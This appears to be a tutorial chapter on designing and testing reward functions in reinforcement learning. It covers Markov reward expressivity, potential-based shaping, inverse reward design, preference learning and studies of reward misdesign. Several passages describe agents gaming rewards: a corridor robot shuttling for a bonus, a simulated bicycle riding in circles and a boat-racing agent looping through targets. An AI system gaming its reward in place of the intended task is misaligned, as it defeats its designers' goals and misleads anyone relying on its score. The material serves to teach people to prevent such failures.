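A designer's dislike of risk can violate temporal indifference. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 point by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If its designer cares enough about a predictable total, the best plan is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. The better choice then depends on the earlier step, and a reward based only on the current step cannot express that preference.

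Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from tasks instead of axioms. In the simplest version of their problem, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if it makes all of them equally good and better than every other policy. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, and found tasks that no such reward can express.

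Their central example has two states and two actions. As an illustration, picture a robot that alternates between a west room and an east room and plays a high or a low note in each. Its designer wants the two notes to differ, and doesn't care which room gets which. Let w(high) and w(low) be the rewards for the notes in the west room, and e(high) and e(low) those in the east. If the robot starts in the west, its first two steps earn:

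| Policy (west, east) | Acceptable? | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| High, low | Yes | w(high) + γe(low) |
| Low, high | Yes | w(low) + γe(high) |
| High, high | No | w(high) + γe(high) |
| Low, low | No | w(low) + γe(low) |

The same two steps then repeat forever, so these amounts rank the policies. The amounts for the two acceptable policies have the same total as those for the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. For example, giving one point for a high note in the west and one for a low note in the east makes "high, low" the best policy, but "low, high" then earns nothing and comes last.

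The same difficulty arises if a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets in each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Rewards could express fewer tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their tasks by picking policies at random, so this experiment can't show how often designers run into the problem.

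The same test can also construct rewards. For each acceptable policy, it calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these frequencies. The requirement that an acceptable policy have a higher return than an unacceptable one is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. This takes a reasonable amount of computing, but the designer has to know the transition probabilities and be able to list the acceptable policies, and a designer who can do both has little need for a learning agent.

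One way around these limits is to add information to the state. Bowling and colleagues point out that the two-room task violates temporal indifference, because the better note in the east depends on the note in the west. The designer can include the last note played in the state, and give one point whenever the new note differs from it. The reward is then an ordinary Markov reward again, but there are more states, and the agent has to observe or remember the last note. The corridor problem already uses this method, because its state records whether the robot is carrying the parcel. Without that record, no reward could depend on delivery.

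Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in how they act in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this preference as a goal, since both policies produce the same histories.

Designers can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a combination of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one reward could count high notes and another low notes, and the designer would accept only policies that earn some of each. A standard learner maximises one number, so using several rewards requires a different kind of learner.

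A third approach is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "the robot always plays a low note after a high one". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that linear temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express an ordering of policies that the other can't. A history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so temporal logic suits firm rules better than trade-offs.

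Enlarging the state will usually be the practical choice, because it doesn't require changing the learner. But even when a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to find it. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Littman and co-authors about how hard it is to choose meaningful penalties for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a household robot needs a number for both.

### Sparse and dense rewards

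The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero on nearly every move. Sparse rewards are easy to write and leave little room for misunderstanding, because they usually repeat the success measure, but they are hard to learn from. The coin-tossing robot crosses the five-cell corridor in 16 moves on average, but it would need 100² = 10,000 moves to cross one with 101 cells. Until it first gets across, every attempt earns zero, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them.

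A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a controller for a self-driving bicycle using a reward that sums several hand-chosen terms. The controller receives a constant reward for each time step the bicycle stays up, further rewards for matching a target speed and a target heading, and penalties for jerky control.

Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, distinguish two purposes that these terms serve. Part of a reward defines the task, and part provides "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. The bicycle's task is to match the target speed and heading. The constant reward for staying up is partly a hint, since the designers include it to speed up learning as well as to encourage stability. Adding such hints is called reward shaping. It is risky because the agent maximises the total reward and cannot tell which parts define the task and which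 are hints.

### A bonus that stops the deliveries

Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 0 with the parcel, the discount factor is 0.95, and delivery at cell 4 now earns 10 points and ends the episode. To encourage the robot to set off, the designer adds 1 point for every entry to cell 1. If it goes straight to the door, it collects the bonus on its first move and the main reward on its fourth:

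1 + 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 9.57

The robot can also step back to cell 0 and enter cell 1 again. Shuttling like this for ever earns a point on every second move:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26

The best policy from cell 0 therefore never delivers the parcel. A perfect learner would find this policy, and a better algorithm or more training would only find it sooner. (The calculation treats the 20-move limit as a training device that the learner looks past. If the limit were a real deadline that the robot could observe, its best plan would be to shuttle eight times and deliver on the twentieth move, for about 9.96.)

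The designer could raise the reward for delivery to 11 points, so that going straight to the door returns about 10.43 and beats shuttling. But the reward needed depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, shuttling returns about 50, and the designer would need to offer 51 points at the door. At γ = 0.9, the original bonus does no harm, since shuttling returns only 5.26 and delivery 8.29. A designer could test the bonus at 0.9, find nothing wrong, and then cause the robot to shuttle by raising γ to make it more far-sighted.

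Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same trouble in a real project, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

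Klassen reduces the problem to a few states, with 100 points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 point per move. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a step forward worth 2 points, while a step back loses only 1. An agent therefore gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and without discounting, enough repetitions will earn more than the reward for any goal.

### Shaping with a potential

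The remedy is to charge the agent for going back exactly what it earned for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Over an episode of T moves, the extra rewards add up, with discounting, to

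[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses the same discounted amount on departure, so all the potentials in between cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's choices can't affect. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

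In the corridor, the designer could drop the bonus and set a loaded robot's potential to its cell number. The potential at the door would be zero because delivery ends the episode. The rewards then compare as follows.

| Move | Reward with the bonus | Reward with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cell 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cell 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cell 2 to 1 | 1 | −1.05 |
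| Cell 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Cell 3 to 2 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Cell 3 to the door | 10 | 7 |
| **Return from shuttling between 0 and 1** | **10.26** | **0** |
| **Return from delivering** | **9.57** | **8.57** |

The robot still gets a bonus for its first move to the right. If it steps back, it loses 1 point one move later, which is worth 0.95 when discounted to the time of the first move, so moving back and forth earns exactly nothing. Delivery returns 8.57, the same as without shaping, because Φ is zero at cell 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by noting that single moves within a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem guarantees only that no loop becomes profitable relative to the original task.

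The agent should earn the change in potential rather than the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts these two styles of shaping. If the robot received its cell number as a reward on every move before delivery, it could step back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for a return of about 48, compared with about 14 for delivering.

The condition on terminal states is easy to break by accident. Suppose the potential is steeper, at ten times the cell number, and the software treats the 20-move limit as a true ending without resetting the potential to zero. A robot in cell 3 when time runs out then keeps 0.95²⁰ × 30, or about 10.75, which is more than the 8.57 for delivering, so it does best to loiter near the door. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), training in finite-length episodes commonly breaks the guarantee in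 this way, although the paper's own method allows non-zero final potentials in exchange for faster learning. If the limit exists only for training, the bootstrapping that Pardo and colleagues recommend also solves the problem, because the shaped value of the last state is lower than its unshaped value by exactly its potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a worse policy optimal in some MDP. A designer who knows a particular environment well may be able to use a plain bonus safely, as at γ = 0.9 in the corridor, but must check each case.

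The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the best achievable return from each state. In the corridor, that is 8.57 at cell 0, then 9.03, 9.5 and 10. Every move towards the door then earns zero in total and every move away earns less, so a robot that looked only one move ahead would act perfectly. Anyone who has these numbers has already solved the problem, so in practice the designer has to estimate them. Klassen describes a test problem from Ng and colleagues' paper, a grid where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move, and each move costs 1 point, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A state 20 squares away gets −25, and the goal gets zero, as the theorem requires.

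A poor estimate slows learning but does not change the goal. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping with a potential produces the same updates as leaving the reward alone and adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess that the learner can correct with experience, so it is fairly safe to get it from an unreliable source, such as the vision-language model used in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

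Researchers have extended the method to potentials that change during training, and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee is harder to keep when potentials also depend on actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to turn any Markov reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time, and how Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group proposed gradually reducing the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

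### The written reward as evidence

Potential-based shaping keeps hints from corrupting the task reward, but it can't help if the task reward leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward for one environment and then puts the robot in another. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it based on the environment the designer had in mind.

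The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in the training environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward. The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations has the robot work out how it would behave in training under the written reward, and then treat that behaviour as if it were β demonstrations by an expert.

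Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer never thinks of lava, but it covers 5% of the test maps. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for two possibilities, that lava carries no penalty and that it carries a penalty of 10 points. Neither would have changed the robot's route in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is true, and both keep a probability of one half.

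The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. If it maximised the expected reward, it would treat lava as carrying an average penalty of 5 points and would cross it for a big enough shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample many possible rewards and plan for the worst of them at each step. The worst case depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies, so this method needs a reference point. If the starting state counts as zero under every sampled reward, for example, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

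The experiments compared how often a robot using this method and a robot that took the written reward literally entered lava. In one version, the robots could recognise lava but had no reliable reward for it. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, which resembled the target in one sensor's readings and grass in the other's. The robot using this method entered lava less often in both versions.

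In the harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no direct indicator of terrain. When the designer fitted a reward to the raw measurements from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were close to those of the easy versions. Every method did much worse when the designer instead trained a classifier to sort terrain into dirt, grass and target, and attached rewards to its output. Any lava cell that the classifier labeled as a target became attractive.

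Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot of this kind avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer instead. The method requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the robot's features, and it assumes that designers make simple, independent errors. No human designers took part in the study, and in the easy versions the written reward was drawn at random.

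The assumption about competence also limits which mistakes the method can catch. A designer who adds the bonus at cell 1 has written a reward that already fails in the training corridor, and a robot that trusted the designer would conclude that the designer wants it to shuttle. Inverse reward design protects against rewards that fail only in new surroundings. If a reward fails in the original ones, a person still has to watch the robot and revise the numbers.

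### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't describe in a formula, but they are less dependable at scoring it on a numerical scale. Abel and colleagues cite a study by MacGlashan and colleagues in which the rewards people gave tended to depend on the agent's whole current policy, not just on what it had done in the present state. For example, a teacher may praise a beginner for a step but be indifferent when an expert takes the same one.

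Comparisons ask less of people. The designer shows someone two short recordings of the agent, A and B, and asks which is better. A program then fits a reward function, often a neural network, to many such answers. A common model of the answers is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two recordings. A difference of 2 points in favour of A, for instance, corresponds to an 88% chance that the person prefers A. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the answers as well as possible, and an ordinary learner then trains on the fitted reward. In the corridor, someone who saw one recording of a delivery and one of a robot shuttling would have no trouble choosing, and wouldn't need to know anything about discount factors.

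This relieves the designer of writing the reward function, but they still have to choose who compares the recordings (or what grader stands in for those people), how the question is worded, and how long the recordings are. The designer also decides what the reward network observes. If it receives only the cell number, it can't learn to distinguish a loaded robot from an empty one, however carefully people answer. As the agent improves, it produces behaviour unlike any in the early recordings, so the designer must decide when to collect more comparisons.

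Even unlimited answers may not determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function each kind of data cannot reveal, and which of those changes matter for a given use. For example, if the two recordings are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. The constant is harmless in a task where every episode has the same length.

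The corridor isn't such a task, because delivery ends the episode. Suppose the true reward is 10 for delivery only, with γ = 0.95, and the fitted reward is 1 point higher on every move. Delivering now returns about 12.3, while wandering for ever returns 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Even if all the comparisons were correct and the network matched every one, the robot would never reach the door. The designer therefore has to fix the constant some other way, for example by including recordings of different lengths or by setting the reward for an idle move to zero.

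## Testing and revising the specification

Designers mostly design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward and train again. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The practice extends beyond driving. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

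Knox and colleagues object that the reward helps define the problem, so a designer who tunes it until a particular learner does well is changing the problem to suit the solution. The tuned reward may then work only with that learner, training length and environment. They accept that a designer may tune hints that are separate from the task reward, and may correct the task reward itself if watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what counts as success.

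### Checks before any training

A calculation on paper can reveal some faults. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Fault | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 publications included hints |
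| Order of preference | A clearly worse outcome has the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward favours acting even when failure is too likely | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour | A race car that stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something people care about | Passengers' comfort |
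| Overlapping outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to help a learner | 8 of 8 teams |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits part of the specification | 9 of 10 publications |

Hints can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also penalizes a car for moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used hints, and none of the eight described them separately from the task reward or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy.

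To check a reward's order of preference, a designer picks two trajectories (records of what happens in an episode) that everyone would rank the same way and compares their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return. Under one of these seven, the car received points every tenth of a second equal to its speed in metres per second minus 0.1, and lost 10 points in a collision. At 5 metres a second, the collision penalty cancelled out about 0.2 seconds of driving. They estimated that the drive that ended in a crash returned about 600 points, and staying parked returned −50.

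The two remaining rewards ranked the crash below parking, but a reward can get this order right and still allow far too many crashes. One of them, designed by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, and they ignored discounting.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
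|---|---|---|
| Stay parked until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Cross safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

Let p be the probability of a safe crossing at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Then

−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as soon as the car manages slightly more than five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 110 metres. Discounting by the project's γ of 0.99 at every step would raise the requirement only to about seven crossings per crash.

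All nine rewards allowed a higher crash rate than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Even the strictest allowed a rate 2,000 times as high. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The estimates also depend on assumed routes and speeds, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a gap this large.

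A designer can also use the same calculation in reverse to set a penalty. To require 1,000 kilometres, or 50,000 crossings, per collision at the intersection, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 points to about 90,000. One objection is that an agent that crashes constantly early in training would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

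The time limit also affects the result. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, staying parked returns −3, and driving becomes preferable at about two safe crossings per crash. With a longer limit, the same reward therefore favors driving even at a higher crash rate. Readers can't learn this from the reward function alone, yet only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, episode endings and decision interval. Knox and colleagues suspect that incomplete descriptions correlate with faulty rewards, but they haven't tested this.

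Checking for missing outcomes takes more judgement. A reward proportional to progress along the route gives equal value to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most people would prefer the second. Weighing several outcomes is also hard when they have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money, since government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

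### Thirty people and a small grid

Booth and colleagues observed 30 people designing a reward for a task small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The participants, from four American research universities, were 17 doctoral students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

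The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step and lasts until the agent drinks. The success measure is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger matches the success measure, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added hints to the reward.

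To test each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy and compared it with the best policy for the success measure. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed in every layout. This means 53% of participants wrote a reward that failed to express the task, and even a perfect learner would have failed with it.

The main cause was that people rated situations one at a time. Most participants (83%) reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and the other two fell in between. One of them gave 1 point for the best case, −1 for the worst, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away, and the chance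 of getting there before thirst returns is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the agent gets thirsty on the way, it loses a point at every step until it is back at the water, where it could have earned 0.3 a step by staying. Only 30% of participants commented on how rewards add up over time.

Participants tried about four rewards each and didn't always submit the best one. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of the rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants they assessed, 15 (68%) had overfitted. They left out another eight, who had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easy layouts. The 68% figure needs some caution. Scores add up steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, so 20,000 points is only four steps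 per episode. The retraining also didn't take into account the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so the results can't distinguish a reward that worked well only with those from one that was a poor choice anyway.

### Why a reward can suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues' computer experiments give better evidence of overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the reward functions by the agents' success during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the reward functions again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates, and ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between those for pairs of discount factors. The discount factor results are less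 surprising, because a new discount factor can change which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN, which estimates the return of each action with a neural network and learns from stored experience. It scored 107 with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly from recent experience. They had picked this reward for its extreme gap, so they ran 30 more trials with it. The average scores were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

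One reason for such gaps is that rewards affect exploration. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action and always picks the highest. If every move loses 1 point, each action it tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries them all. If every move gains 1 point, the first action it tries looks best, and it may never try another. In a task of fixed length, both rewards define the same goal, since they differ only by a constant. A learner that acts at random one time in ten would try every action under either reward.

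Booth and colleagues suggest that large rewards combined with a high learning rate may keep a learner from converging within the training time. The length of training can also matter, because designers usually tune with short runs, which favour rewards that speed up early learning, and may then train the final agent for much longer.

Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival on it, the rival may lose because of the reward. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one as a training setting that can change with the learner. The plain success measure is also worth trying first, since it was the best of all 107 rewards for A2C and a related algorithm, PPO.

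### Tools that help designers

Since people are better at comparing outcomes than at scoring them, one kind of tool measures how well a reward agrees with their comparisons. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which applies Kendall's tau to pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

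P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, whereas a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally. With a hundred pairs and the same single disagreement, it would be 0.98, although the reward would still rank a car that crashes on one trip in ten above parking.

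Eleven practitioners used the coefficient to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, or 95% if they also had a plot of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient, but the time they saved was not statistically significant. The ranking of trajectories came directly from the success measure, so it may have been more accurate than a real expert's ranking.

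Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. All 11 could watch video clips, see an expert's preferences among them, and check each clip's return under their current weights. Six also had the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the rewards from the other five.

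The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny and the results within them varied widely. The second group's average and standard error match those of one complete success and four complete failures. The coefficient saved little labour, since participants with it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, against 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly.

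A designer who changes a reward to fix the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then treats each one as evidence about a common true reward, as in inverse reward design, and combines them. They tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. On average, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap in true reward between the robot's behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 69.8% smaller.

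In further tests on grids, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, each separate problem was as hard as the whole, and with only two, both methods were easy. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The participants were online workers, and the experimenters showed them the path the robot should take. The study therefore tested how well people can find numbers that produce a known behaviour, but not how well they can decide what the behaviour should be.

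Someone also has to choose the environments for testing. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a tool that keeps a set of possible true rewards that fit the designer's work so far, and proposes the environment that should narrow them down most. Fourteen robotics experts used it to revise a reward for a simulated car merging into another lane. The resulting rewards led to fewer faults, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards revised on random environments or on the most crowded ones. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash, although crowded roads are an obvious test. The method needs a simulator and a wide range of candidate environments, and must solve many planning problems for each proposal.

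### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a faulty reward or simulator wastes every training run that follows. The designer can first work out on paper the returns of a success, a failure, an episode in which the agent does nothing, and the highest-reward loop anyone can think of, using the real discount factor and time limit. This exposes faulty rewards, such as the bonus at cell 1 of the corridor, that rank outcomes wrongly or encourage too much risk or going in circles.

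The next step is to run a scripted policy and a random one in the simulator. The scripted policy exposes programming errors, because its return should match the one calculated on paper. In the original corridor, fetching the parcel and delivering it should return 0.59. A return of 0.53 would suggest that the reward arrives one step late, and a return of zero would suggest that the program never registers the parcel. If the random policy's return is close to zero, the rewards may be too rare or the time limit too short. The random policy also provides a baseline. The coin-tossing robot delivers the parcel in 43% of episodes, so a trained robot that delivers it in 45% has learned almost nothing.

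The designer can also use the logs from these runs to check for missing observations. This involves fitting two models that predict the next observation and the reward. One receives the current observation and action, and the other also receives earlier observations or a hidden variable from the simulator. If the second predicts better on fresh data, the agent lacks information that affects what happens next. In the corridor, a move right from cell 3 earns 1 with the parcel and 0 without it. If both cases are equally common, a model that receives only the cell number can do no better than predict 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time. A model that also receives the carrying bit makes no errors. The difference between the two models' errors matters more than the size of either, because some error may come from chance, which no extra input can remove. Better predictions are a reason to try giving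 the agent the extra input, but they don't prove that the agent needs it, because the missing information may not affect which action is best.

Training is worthwhile only after that, in short runs with several random seeds. An easy version of the task, such as one where the robot starts next to the door with the parcel, exposes faults in the learner like an unsuitable learning rate. If the agent learns the easy version but makes no progress on the full one, the likely causes are rare rewards, too many actions or a decision interval that is too short. Trying a second algorithm helps show whether the reward is at fault or just doesn't suit the first algorithm. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that one short run with one algorithm is a poor basis for choosing between rewards.

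Watching the trained agent exposes loopholes that may not show in its score. Amodei and Clark of OpenAI described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Their agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle through the same few targets. Its score rose as it got better at circling, so its learning curve looked like success. Plotting the share of races it finished would have revealed the failure. Knox and colleagues cite this case among several where agents travel in loops to collect the same reward repeatedly. They found no loophole this drastic in the driving papers, and think this may be because trial and error catches the worst ones.

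They also suggest confirming a loophole by taking a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward needs correcting. If it has the lower return, the reward already favours the better behaviour and the learner has failed to find it, so more training or a different algorithm may help.

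When a test fails, the designer should change one thing and repeat the tests that the change could affect. Someone who changes the reward, the algorithm and the learning rate together can't tell which change made the difference. Booth and colleagues had the same difficulty in judging their participants' work, because participants could change any part of a design between attempts. To compare versions later, the designer should record the whole specification, including the time limit and the decision interval, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the success measure. Repeated revision can also overfit the reward to the test cases, so the designer should reserve some environments and random seeds for a final test.

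## How much of the result comes from the specification

Testing and revising a specification is worth the effort only if the specification accounts for much of the agent's performance. To find out whether it does, researchers need some experiments that change only the specification and others that change only the learner. *Learning to Locomote* points out that experiments on learners are much more common.

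### Changing the problem but not the learner

A small change to a problem can make a different policy best. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated where this happens in a small problem by solving it exactly, so their results don't depend on any learner. In the problem, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when the battery is low, recharge. A search earns 1 point, unless the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot.

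In one version, a search on a low battery has a 40% chance of ending in a rescue. With γ = 0.9, the robot should recharge on a low battery if the penalty for a rescue is more than about 0.67 points, and search if it is less. Another version varies the reward for waiting. If the reward is below about 0.55 points, the robot should search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. If it is between 0.55 and 1, the robot should search until the battery is low and then wait. Waiting never changes the battery level, so a designer who sets the reward at 0.6 to encourage occasional waiting will get a robot that eventually stops searching permanently.

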